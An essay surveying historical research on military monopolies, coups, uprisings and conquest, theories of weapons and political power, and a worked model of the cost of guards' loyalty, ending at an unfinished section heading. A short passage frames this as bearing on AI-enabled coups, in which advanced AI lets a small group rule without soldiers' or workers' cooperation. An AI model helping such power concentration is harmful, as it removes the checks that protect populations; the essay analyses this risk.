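# Military monopolies and political power: the historical record and what it implies for advanced AI

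## What a military monopoly is and how regimes fall

A military monopoly is a position in which one group controls a weapon or force that no rival can match or soon acquire. The group may be a state, an army, a ruling family or a faction within any of them. Historians, political scientists and economists have studied whether such control gives a group lasting power over everyone else. Complete monopolies have been rare, but partial ones are common, and their holders have fared very differently. Advanced arms have helped many governments outlast protest, yet most of the dictators who lost power irregularly after the Second World War were removed by people inside their own governments and armies.

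The words "or soon acquire" in the definition distinguish monopoly from superiority, a weaker advantage that rivals can soon match. In the early 1860s Prussia had the breech-loading rifle, which fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader and which a soldier could reload lying down. Only a few of Prussia's allies had adopted it before the wars against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) reports that by 1870 only a few states were still without it. Prussia had superiority rather than a monopoly, because any government with money could close the gap within a few years. Most of the historical evidence concerns superiority.

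A monopoly can also rest on organisation and doctrine. Hariri and Wingender leave these out of their definition of arms technology, which covers only equipment designed to kill, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. A scattered population may be unable to match a small body of drilled troops, even if its muskets are just as good.

### Force, right and the reach of a monopoly

The sociologist Max Weber used "monopoly" in a different sense, to mean a monopoly on the right to use force. In the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the modern state by its successful claim, within its own borders, to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Other institutions and private persons may use force only as far as the state permits, whereas in earlier times many institutions, beginning with the kin group, used it routinely. A state can meet this definition without having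 better weapons than its neighbours, or even than its citizens.

Costa Rica shows the difference between a state in Weber's sense and a military monopoly. It disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only the small arms of its police. It remained a state in Weber's sense, but had no military monopoly against a neighbouring army. An occupying army, by contrast, can have weapons that nobody in the country can resist but no accepted right to use them. Weber agreed with Trotsky that every state is founded on force, but added that force is neither the normal nor the only means of the state. Most of the time people obey for other reasons, so it is hard to tell from a regime's survival how much its weapons contributed.

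Military monopolies also differ in whom they are held against. A government may have an overwhelming advantage over its own subjects but none over other states. A few dozen old tanks are enough against an unarmed crowd but not against a neighbour with newer ones. Conversely, the United States alone had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, which gave it a monopoly over every other state, but an atomic bomb is of no use to a government facing a march on its own capital. Hariri and Wingender originally set out to explain repression at home, so their study left out ballistic missiles and other weapons that governments rarely use internally.

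A state is also made up of many people. When a government has the only tanks in the country, the state as a whole holds a monopoly over its subjects, but the president may not hold one over the general who commands the tanks.

### Three ways to lose power by force

Regime change is the replacement of the ruling group, or of the rules by which it governs, rather than of a single office-holder. The second half of this definition is close to the one in Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018). *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* defines a regime as the set of formal and informal rules essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. If a constitution prescribes elections but a circle of officers actually picks the president, the officers' choice is the rule that counts. Violent replacement can come from below, from within or from outside.

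An uprising is a mass challenge to a government, armed or unarmed, from outside the state apparatus. In Romania in December 1989, for example, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara after nearly a decade of shortages. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries and, when that failed, ordered the security forces to clear the streets. The government still had far more firepower than the crowd, but as protest spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial.

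A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state, usually officers or officials. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) narrows this definition to overt attempts to unseat the chief executive, which excludes rumours and foiled plots. The attempt can be bloodless, and civilians can start it. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne concede is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 therefore failed, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

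In a conquest, a foreign power overthrows the regime. Idi Amin's military regime in Uganda, for example, fell to the Tanzanian army in 1979. Foreign backing alone does not make an overthrow a conquest. The 1953 coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, would probably not have happened without CIA influence, but Powell and Thyne classify it as a coup because Iranians carried it out.

Researchers have often blurred these boundaries. Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier lists of coups and checked the doubtful entries against news archives. Among the events that did not meet their definition of a coup, 153 were insurgent fighting, 43 were popular protests and 18 were attacks by foreign governments or mercenaries. Anyone who used such a list to test whether better weapons prevent coups would have counted some civil war fighting as coups.

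The danger from within has removed far more dictators than the other two. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. Regime insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

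Data covering a longer period give a similar ranking. Djuve and colleagues summarise their data on more than 2,000 regimes since the French Revolution in *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* (2020). Coups and foreign interventions together account for roughly half of all breakdowns, and popular revolts for only 5 per cent. In many of the remaining cases, the people in power guided the change themselves, as in Spain after Franco's death. The 5 per cent figure probably understates the role of crowds. When a mass revolt leads to a military coup, the researchers have to choose one as the main cause, although they separately record every process that contributed. That choice can be hard, as in Romania, where the crowd and the army's refusal both mattered.

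A weapon may protect a regime against one of these dangers and leave it open to another. *Jumping the Gun* (2023), an earlier study by Hariri and Wingender, reports that advanced arms make every form of regime change less likely except military coups. The basic reason for the exception is that the people who operate the weapons can also turn them on the ruler, which is known as the guard problem.

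The careers of individual dictators follow the same pattern. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have gathered so much power that their allies no longer can. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi both became established autocrats. This protected them from their allies, the most common danger to dictators, but not from rarer dangers. A foreign occupier then removed Hussein, and a popular uprising removed Qaddafi.

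Evidence about how regimes fall should be matched to the threat it concerns. Palace guards and coup records are evidence about threats from within the regime, protests about threats from the population, and colonial wars about threats from outside. Crushing every protest for thirty years does not show that a regime is safe from its own generals.

### The ruler and the system

People arguing about weapons and power often conflate two meanings of "stability." It can mean the survival of the ruler or the survival of the system, which consists of the ruling group and its rules.

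When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, they hoped to end his secular regime. But Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the inner circle, took over and the regime survived. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) compares this with two cases in which mass protests drove out a dictator and the regime fell too. After Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in 2011, members of the old elite cooperated in moving the country towards democracy. After the Shah of Iran left in 1979, clerics built a new autocracy.

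Egypt's outcome was the more common one. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to regime change, and that more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Some of the coups that removed Svolik's 205 dictators left the system in place and only replaced one member of the ruling group with another, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

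A regime can also fall while its ruler stays in power. In a self-coup, a sitting leader seizes powers that the rules do not allow. Djuve and colleagues class Prussia's counter-revolution of December 1848 as a self-coup. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups because the leader is the perpetrator, not the target, so their counts omit an important way for someone who already commands the armed forces to take more power.

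Estimates of how long regimes last depend heavily on what counts as a regime's end. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating changes of leader as changes of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. Counting only democratisations overstates their survival by 100 per cent, because it misses every autocracy that was replaced by another. Researchers with similar definitions still disagree about when a regime ends. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues break it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, because an elected prime minister with real power had given way to a personal monarchy. Across the countries and years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes and democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925. Anyone claiming that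 a weapon made regimes last longer therefore needs to specify whether they mean the leader's rule, a particular regime or autocracy in general.

### Four questions for the evidence

People concerned about artificial intelligence now consult this history because they suspect that AI may end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on that risk, points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants. Advanced AI might let a small group do without them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that strikes and uprisings would lose their power if machines did all the economic and military work, though it also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude draws on the same history. As quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the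 California Law Review, it asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. These arguments all assume that needing other people's cooperation restrained the well-armed in the past, which can be checked against the historical record.

The check involves four questions, the first of which is who gains from a superior weapon. The gain may go to the state that pays for it, to the ruler personally, to the officers who command it, or to a social class that can afford it when others cannot.

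Any claim that a military monopoly protects a regime has to specify whether the threat it removes is uprising, coup or conquest, and whether the ruler or the political system survived.

How long a military advantage lasts depends partly on how its holder behaves. Hariri and Wingender found that states adopted new arms sooner when they were at war or when a neighbour had already done so, which suggests that a weapon spreads faster once others have reason to fear it. Even a short advantage can have lasting effects if its holder uses the time to disarm rivals or change the rules.

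The holder of a military monopoly may still need other people's support, since most dictators do not personally control enough to govern alone. When Bashar al-Assad became president of Syria in 2000, he inherited an army and a security apparatus, yet Svolik's account of the succession is mostly about the coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and party officials that Assad's father had assembled to support it. Scholars understand less than one might expect about why such people go along, especially the armed ones. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Hariri and Wingender quote, complained that "we still do not know why people with guns obey people without them".

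## Theories of how weapons decide who rules

The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca wrote that the class that "bears the lance or holds the musket" regularly forces its rule on the class that works. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) quote this line in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, then ask why so many armies serve a civilian elite instead. Aristotle, George Orwell and the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued similarly to Mosca that whoever does the fighting, or can afford to, ends up with a share in government. Since 2000, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of bargaining to work out what a ruler must give the population and the soldiers to stop either from taking over.

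### Who can afford to fight

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle matched the kinds of armed force in the Greek world to kinds of constitution. He expected a strong oligarchy where the country suits cavalry, because the inhabitants depend on horsemen for their safety and only rich men can keep horses. He linked heavy infantry to another form of oligarchy, since this service still suits the rich better than the poor. He called light troops and the navy wholly democratic.

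Elsewhere in the book, Aristotle described much the same pattern as a historical sequence. Cavalrymen ruled the first Greek states after the kings, he wrote, because nobody yet knew how to drill infantry, and undrilled infantry was useless. Then cities grew, the heavy infantry became stronger, and "more had a share in the government", in the translation that Stokes-Avery quotes in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*. Heavy infantry seems fairly popular in this passage, although the earlier one the book gives makes it look oligarchic. The passages are consistent if the historical one compares heavy infantry with the cavalry that came before it, because more men could afford armour than a horse, though fewer could afford armour than could throw a javelin or pull an oar.

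In this account, the price of equipment shapes who serves in the army, and those who serve gain political power because a city cannot easily refuse the men who defend it. Aristotle also argued that the poor often won civil conflicts because lightly armed men have the advantage over cavalry and heavy infantry. In an early statement of the guard problem, he warned that an oligarchy that recruits its light troops from the lower classes "raises a power against itself", and he advised oligarchs to train their own young sons for the role instead.

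Aristotle's theory would be less plausible if the poor governed cities where cavalry decided the wars, or if the rich kept every office in cities whose poor rowers won their battles for generations. A correlation between cavalry and oligarchy would be weak evidence for the theory, because rulers also choose whom to arm. As Stokes-Avery reads him, Aristotle thought that the rich kept control partly because the law obliged them to serve and let the poor opt out. In such a city, the oligarchy produces the narrow army. The useful cases are those where a new way of fighting arrived from outside, whether or not the constitution changed afterwards.

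George Orwell's theory concerns who can get hold of weapons rather than who serves in the army. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article of October 1945, he argued that an age will tend towards despotism when its dominant weapon, the one that decides most fighting, is expensive or hard to make. When that weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He listed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

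Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every development had favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one. He feared that the atomic bomb would complete this shift. Two or three great powers might tacitly agree never to use it on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate, which would leave the world "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

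Orwell expected exceptions to his rule, so a single democracy with battleships does not refute it. To test the rule, a historian would have to decide which weapon dominated each period, and how much it cost relative to what ordinary people had, before looking at the governments. If despotism turned out no more common in the periods when the dominant weapon was expensive, the rule would fail. A historian who chose the weapon afterwards could always make the rule fit. Armies in 1945 used both rifles and tanks, for example, so either could be called dominant to suit the regime. Democracy has long survived in the United States and Britain, although both have owned all the weapons Orwell called tyrannical for generations. This at least suggests that something other than the cost of weapons matters a good deal.

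Orwell did not ask which people within the state would control the expensive weapons.

### How many must fight

Andreski's *Military Organization and Society* (1954) uses the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. According to History News Network's summary of the book in *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he saw the ability to compel by violence as the one form of power that cannot be reduced to any other, and thought military organisation matters because it distributes what he called "naked power". If war requires only a few specialists, they or their paymasters will form the top of society, but inequality should shrink if war requires most of the men, because the ability to use violence is then spread widely.

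Stokes-Avery explains that Andreski considered who supplies the equipment as well as the ratio. A large army levels society when its members bring their own arms, but can make society more unequal when the state equips and pays them. Max Weber had called the same distinction fundamental for social history. A soldier who owns his weapon still has it when he disagrees with the government. Andreski's classification also includes the degree of subordination within the army and its cohesion. He thought democracy was most likely where many serve but subordination and cohesion are low. Modern conscript armies are large and have a high degree of subordination, so he credited conscription with egalitarian reforms but did not claim that it had produced democracy.

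Paraguay fits the simple version of the theory poorly. Stokes-Avery, drawing on the sociologist Miguel Centeno, describes it as perhaps the only Latin American country to mobilise on the scale of the European wars, in the War of the Triple Alliance of the 1860s. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, place it among the last countries in the region to adopt effective universal male suffrage, in the 1990s. Andreski's defenders could answer that Paraguay's catastrophic defeat left few armed veterans to demand anything. That is a fair answer, but the theory has so many variables that its defenders can nearly always find an answer. Properly refuting it would require countries where participation stayed high, subordination and cohesion were low by some measure fixed in advance, and inequality still grew.

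Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into civilian rewards, above all rights, "convertibility", and argues that it varies with how militarised the society is. According to the historical work that Stokes-Avery cites, Black Americans, for example, made progress after large wars in which the country needed them as soldiers, but only when the nature of the enemy forced the country to defend its founding ideals and domestic protest movements pressed it to live up to them.

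Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), offer a rival explanation for why mass armies and reform go together. They argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts from the late eighteenth century, elites had to make people willing to fight. Elites therefore provided public goods, extracted less for themselves, and tried to make the population more alike through nation-building. In Andreski's account, rulers make concessions because it is dangerous to refuse a large armed population, whereas here they make them because unwilling soldiers are of little use. Concessions should therefore last as long as the men stay armed if Andreski is right, but under the rival explanation they can lapse after a war, once the state no longer needs conscripts. Nation-building, if it works,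 also lets elites motivate conscripts while giving up less than they would by granting rights.

Both versions depend on states needing millions of soldiers, which they did for only a limited time. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, attributes the growth of armies in the nineteenth century mainly to the railway, which made it possible to move and supply them. It finds little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in mobilisation levels. Later, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made huge armies less desirable. If Andreski was right, ordinary people's leverage as soldiers should have declined as armies shrank.

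Andreski thought that better transport and communications, together with the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed people, would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the whole world. He doubted that even a country with deep liberal traditions, such as the United States, would keep those traditions if it achieved world hegemony.

### When an uprising pays

Suppose that a small elite governs and the poor majority could overthrow it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, worked out when the majority would want to. In their model a revolution hands the whole economy to the poor, for good, but destroys part of it on the way. Let μ be the fraction that survives and s the share of the economy that the poor already own. With no concessions from the elite, the poor prefer revolution whenever

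μ > s.

In the simplest form of the revolution constraint, the poor gain from a revolution if what survives it is worth more than what they own now. If, hypothetically, they own 30 per cent of the economy, a revolution that destroys half of it still leaves them better off, because they would hold all of the remaining 50 per cent. The poor would accept more destruction in a more unequal country.

The elite can try to buy off the poor with taxes and transfers, but opportunities for revolution are temporary. In the model, μ is high in some periods, such as after a failed harvest or a lost war, and zero in others. The poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger passes, so they don't believe a promise to continue. If dangerous periods are rare, even the largest transfer the elite can make is worth less to the poor than the permanent gains from a revolution. The elite then extends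 the vote to the poor, because a majority that can set taxes itself doesn't have to rely on the elite's promises.

When dangerous periods are frequent, the elite can, surprisingly, keep power by redistributing whenever the threat returns. Its promises are believable because it will have to pay again soon. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Anyone who wants to use the exact conditions will need their later correction to the paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018).

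Weapons hardly appear in the original model, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that any attempted revolution succeeds. They also assume that people will join, because the winners can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the gains. Their 2005 book adds repression to the elite's options of concessions and democracy, and the choice depends largely on how much the elite would lose by using it. In El Salvador, elites repressed for a long time and then conceded democracy. In Cuba and Nicaragua, they kept fighting until revolutions overthrew them.

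Hariri and Wingender conclude that better arms ease the revolution constraint and make rulers less likely to grant political rights. That holds if the arms make repression easy at every moment, or make revolution so destructive that μ never exceeds s. A weapon that only makes opportunities for revolt rarer could have the opposite effect. By the logic of the 2000 model, the population would wait longer for its chance but would then have less reason to trust a temporary concession, so the elite would have to offer the vote. Partial military superiority can therefore lead the elite to extend the vote, while a complete monopoly can let it refuse.

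The history that inspired the model offers some support for it. Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because they were competing for new voters, or because they yielded to the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, but argue that fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Researchers have since tried to test the effect of arms directly, using data from the last two centuries.

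### The guard problem

An elite that chooses repression needs people to carry it out, and it cannot make them fully believable promises either. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) point out that dictatorships have no independent court to enforce a bargain between powerful people. They give the example of a coalition of four allies whose strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Any group stronger than the rest of the coalition can eliminate them and divide the spoils, but nothing then stops some of its members from purging the others.

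Within a ruling group, being nearly unbeatable can be worse than being weak. In this example, the other three allies, with a combined strength of 12, eliminate the ally with strength 10. None of them would join the strongest in a coalition of three, because 10 is more than any two of them combined and the strongest could then eliminate its partners. The three weaker allies are safe with one another because no one of them can beat the other two, and no two will turn on the third, since the stronger of that pair could then eliminate the weaker. Gehlbach and colleagues mention the fall of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, after Stalin's death as a possible real case. If the strongest ally had strength 13 instead of 10, it would win, because it could defeat the other three together.

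Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni modelled the relationship between an elite and its army. The elite wants soldiers to prevent democracy, which would tax it, but the soldiers can also seize power for themselves. If they do, they tax the country as heavily as possible and divide the proceeds. The elite can do without an army and accept democracy, build one and risk a coup, or build one and pay the soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive. Call the chance that a coup succeeds γ, a soldier's income under a military dictatorship *w*<sub>M</sub>, and the living of an ordinary worker in a democracy *a*. A failed coup leads to democracy in the model, and the plotters go back to ordinary work without further punishment. The lowest wage that keeps a soldier loyal is

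*w* = βγ*w*<sub>M</sub> + β(1 − γ)*a*,

where β, a number below one, is the weight that people give to the next period compared with this one.

The total wage bill is this wage multiplied by the number of soldiers, and it has two parts. The first is βγ times the most revenue the country could yield, whatever the size of the army, because soldiers in power would divide all the revenue among themselves. The second compensates soldiers for the civilian life they would return to, and it shrinks with the army. A smaller army therefore saves the elite money, but the bill never falls below the first part. If a coup succeeds half the time and β is close to one, even a tiny army costs the elite nearly half of the maximum revenue a military government could raise.

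A new democracy that inherits such an army is in a worse position because it has no use for a force built to repress its own voters and will disband it when it can. The soldiers know this, so only money paid now will satisfy them. As an invented example, if β is 0.95 and soldiers earn three times as much under a military dictatorship as in civilian life, the model's formula implies that the democracy can afford to prevent a coup only if the coup's chance of success is below about 8 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a foreign threat helps, because the democracy will still need its army next year and can believably promise to keep it. In Guatemala and El Salvador, the armies that elites had created to repress the poor became strong enough to set up their own dictatorships in the 1950s.

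In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), Svolik approached the same problem by examining how strong dictators let their armies become. He observes that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop an uprising of several tens of thousands. Only the army can do that, and arming it for the task creates the guard problem. A dictator who faces little mass opposition, or who accepts the risk of an uprising, can keep the army weak and obedient. Tunisia's rulers did this for decades. They occasionally called out the army, as in the bread riots of 1984, but the soldiers returned to barracks immediately afterward.

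Dictators who face an overwhelming threat from below must give the army whatever it asks for. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to widen the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

Between these extremes, the government and the military bargain by taking risks. The government defies the generals to find out whether they mean their threats, and sometimes the generals carry them out. Svolik's example is Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's elected prime minister, who forced out one army chief in 1998, tried to dismiss the next in 1999 and lost office in a coup. Military intervention should therefore be most likely when the threat from the population is moderate, and Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, reports that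 data on interventions from many countries support this. Weapons that reduce an overwhelming popular threat to a moderate one might then lead to more coups for a while. Weapons that let the police deal with large crowds might lead to fewer, though the government would then have reason to fear the police too.

### A worked example

A hypothetical ruler expects a revolt of 100,000 people. If each guard can hold off 10 rebels, the ruler needs 10,000 guards. With better weapons, each guard can hold off 100, and the ruler needs only 1,000.

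The guards could also seize power. Suppose power is worth V = 100, a coup succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and the n guards would share the prize equally. Each guard then expects pV/n from a coup, so the ruler must pay a loyalty wage w of at least that much. This is 0.005 each for 10,000 guards and 0.05 each for 1,000. The total wage bill, nw, is at least pV = 50 regardless of the number of guards.

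If each guard suffers a penalty c when a coup fails, the ruler's total bill falls to pV − (1 − p)nc. With c = 0.002, the ruler pays 40 for the large force and 49 for the small one.

| Guards | People each can hold off | Wage per guard, no penalty | Total bill, no penalty | Wage per guard, c = 0.002 | Total bill, c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.004 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.049 | 49 |
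| 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.499 | 49.9 |

Better weapons reduce the number of guards a ruler needs, but not the total cost of their loyalty. If the ruler also threatens punishment, better weapons raise that cost, because each guard in a smaller force would get a much larger share from a coup and the same penalty deters him less. With a penalty of c = 0.01, the threat alone keeps 10,000 guards loyal, so their loyalty costs nothing, while the loyalty of 1,000 guards still costs 45. To deter the smaller force equally, the ruler would need a penalty ten times as harsh for each guard, and there is a limit to how harsh a penalty can be.

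### What the result depends on

The example leaves out the costs of food, equipment and the wages that guards could earn elsewhere. All of these costs fall when the force shrinks. Hariri and Wingender find that, for a given military budget, states with better arms keep smaller armies. So a ruler has good reason to want better weapons even if the price of loyalty stays the same.

It also holds the chance of success fixed. A thousand guards may agree on a plot more easily than ten thousand, since coups depend on officers guessing what other units will do. If p rises to 0.6, the bill without penalties rises to 60. The ruler can lower p by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among rival units so that no single one can easily take power. If that cuts p to 0.2, the bill falls to 20. How the guards are organised may therefore matter more for the ruler's security than how many there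 are.

The prize, V, can also rise above 100. A weapon that protects whoever rules from uprisings makes ruling more valuable, and a successful coup would capture the weapon too. If V rises to 150, loyalty costs 75. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a similar effect from natural resources, which give soldiers more to seize.

Equal sharing matters less than it seems to. If ten commanders could order the coup and keep the entire prize, the ruler could ignore the rank and file, but each commander would want 5 and the total would still be 50. The ruler has to pay much more if only some of the guards are needed. If any 500 of the 1,000 could carry out the coup with the same chance of success and exclude the rest from the prize, each potential plotter would expect 0.1. A ruler who cannot tell who will plot would have to pay all 1,000 that amount, for a total of 100, which is the full value of holding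 power.

Guards stay loyal for reasons besides money. The philosopher David Hume, whom Svolik quotes, wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Many dictators recruit guards from their own sect, tribe or home town. In Syria, officers from the Alawi minority, the sect of the ruling Assad family, had reason to fear that all Alawis would suffer if the regime fell. Such ties are probably better at keeping guards from siding with protesters than at preventing coups, because a plotter from the same group can promise to protect it. Hafez al-Assad, then defence minister, took power in 1970 from other members of his own party.

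Even without staging a coup, guards can use political influence to take a larger share of the ruler's gains, or turn to corruption. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models these as separate problems between rulers and security agents. The ruler also has to deal with both the population and the guards, so money spent on one is unavailable for the other. Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, describe dictators who keep the peace by balancing repression against co-optation, until an attempted revolution or coup abruptly ends it.

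The most important assumption is that coercion needs at least one person, other than the ruler, who wants something. Without penalties, the ruler must pay a total of 50 whether there are 10,000 guards, ten or one, and nothing if there are none. As weapons improve and fewer guards are needed, the bill stays at 50 until the ruler needs no guards at all. A long history of rulers who needed fewer and fewer soldiers would therefore be weak evidence about a ruler who needed none. If machines that wanted nothing could also defeat any uprising, the revolution constraint would disappear too.

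Removing the guards from the streets is not enough to reach that limit, because somebody may still build the machines, repair them or hold the codes. One technician with an even chance of redirecting the machines to seize power could demand 50, as much as the ten thousand guards combined.

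## Weapons and ruling groups before the industrial age

If Aristotle and Orwell were right, a new way of fighting should change who governs. Historians have argued that the Greek infantry shield led to citizenship, the stirrup to feudalism and the siege cannon to the modern state. In late medieval France and Scotland, and in Japan from 1588, rulers may instead have shaped how people fought by deciding which weapons their subjects could have. Most of these accounts have since lost ground.

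### Hoplites and citizenship

A hoplite was a Greek foot soldier who carried a thrusting spear and a large round shield and fought in a formation called the phalanx. He paid for his own equipment.

The theory of a "hoplite revolution" starts from a shield that Greek soldiers adopted around 700 BC, which had one grip for the forearm and another for the hand. According to the theory, this shield suited massed infantry so well that tactics changed quickly and aristocrats lost their importance on the battlefield. The farmers who filled the phalanx then demanded a share in government. In *The Hoplite Debate*, Donald Kagan and Gregory Viggiano call this the orthodox view and a grand narrative of how the Greek city-state arose. Victor Davis Hanson gave the fullest modern version, in which independent small farmers made up the phalanx and laid the foundations of Western citizenship. Viggiano adds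 that hoplites first helped tyrants such as Cypselus of Corinth break the old aristocracy, and only later pushed for equality for themselves.

Critics have disputed both how fast the change happened and whether the farmers existed. In the 1960s Anthony Snodgrass examined the armour that Greeks had dedicated at sanctuaries such as Olympia and concluded that they took up the equipment piece by piece. Lin Foxhall found that archaeological surveys of the countryside do not show the spread of farming onto marginal land that Hanson's account requires. Hans van Wees argued that there was hardly any middle class to empower. He reads the evidence from the period as pointing to landowners who could afford to have others do the work, and to everyone else, who often had to hire themselves out. Van Wees thinks the early city was a republic of gentlemen, with equal rights for at most about 15 per cent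 of the population, and that a larger phalanx appeared only at the very end of the sixth century BC. If he is right, the larger phalanx came too late to have put Cypselus in power in the seventh century.

All of these scholars contributed to *Men of Bronze*, which grew out of a 2008 conference at Yale. Its reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review remarked that none of them seemed to have persuaded any of the others. The reviewer still believes in the dense, shoving phalanx, but finds van Wees's two classes inescapable and the phalanx's political effects increasingly uncertain. Book and Sword's *Four Theses on the Hoplite Wars* (2025) treats how hoplites fought as an open question, but describes the argument over revolution or gradual change as a decisive win for the gradualists. So two observers who disagree about the fighting both doubt the political half of the theory.

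Hanson and Viggiano reply that their critics have no complete alternative account. The reviewer has some sympathy with this, although van Wees does offer one. But even the lack of an alternative would not be evidence that shields widened citizenship. Even on van Wees's account, the men with armour were largely the men with rights, as Aristotle would expect, but landed wealth could have given them both the armour and the rights.

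### The stirrup

The stirrup thesis has a longer chain of causes. In 1887 the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner proposed that feudalism, the system in which lords granted land in return for military service, was a side effect of the Franks' turn to mounted shock combat, in which a horseman charges with a lance and strikes with the weight of the moving horse. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup caused this turn. A saddle supports the rider in front and behind but gives little support at the sides. The stirrup added that support, so the rider's hand only had to guide the blow while the horse supplied the force. In a passage that Tedium (2022) reproduces, White wrote that the stirrup "effectively welded horse and rider into a single fighting unit".

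White estimated that one horseman's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen, the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. In his account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel needed many such horsemen in the early eighth century but could not pay them in coin, so he took land from the Church and granted it to men who would serve on horseback. Over generations, they became a warrior aristocracy.

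White's argument holds only if stirrups reached the Franks at the right time, Martel's men used them, shock combat depended on them, and Martel handed out the land to get cavalry. P. H. Sawyer and R. H. Hilton jointly attacked White's work in the journal *Past & Present* in 1963. Sawyer argued that White had drawn large conclusions from scanty evidence about the stirrup, while Hilton dealt with White's similar claims about the plough. The military historian Kelly DeVries thought Sawyer's part excessively harsh, according to *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, from Kwantlen Polytechnic University in Canada.

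Bernard Bachrach's 1970 article did more damage to White's argument because it went through the early medieval sources point by point. In MIT OpenCourseWare's summary (2016), the most damaging objection was that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup. White never replied, and DeVries, quoted in KPU's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, could find no other historian who had defended him by 1992. *The great stirrup controversy* (Gans, 2002) adds that stirrups seem to be useful for shock combat but not necessary. If so, another step in White's argument fails, because Martel could have had his lancers without them.

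White himself wrote that a new device opens a door without forcing anyone through it. He knew that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. This makes his thesis more reasonable than its reputation, but also much weaker. If two peoples had the same device and only one built a society around it, something else must explain the difference. The cost argument does not depend on the stirrup, because horses and mail were expensive with or without it, and a ruler who wanted many horsemen but had little coin had good reason to pay them in land.

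### The longbow that France and Scotland did not adopt

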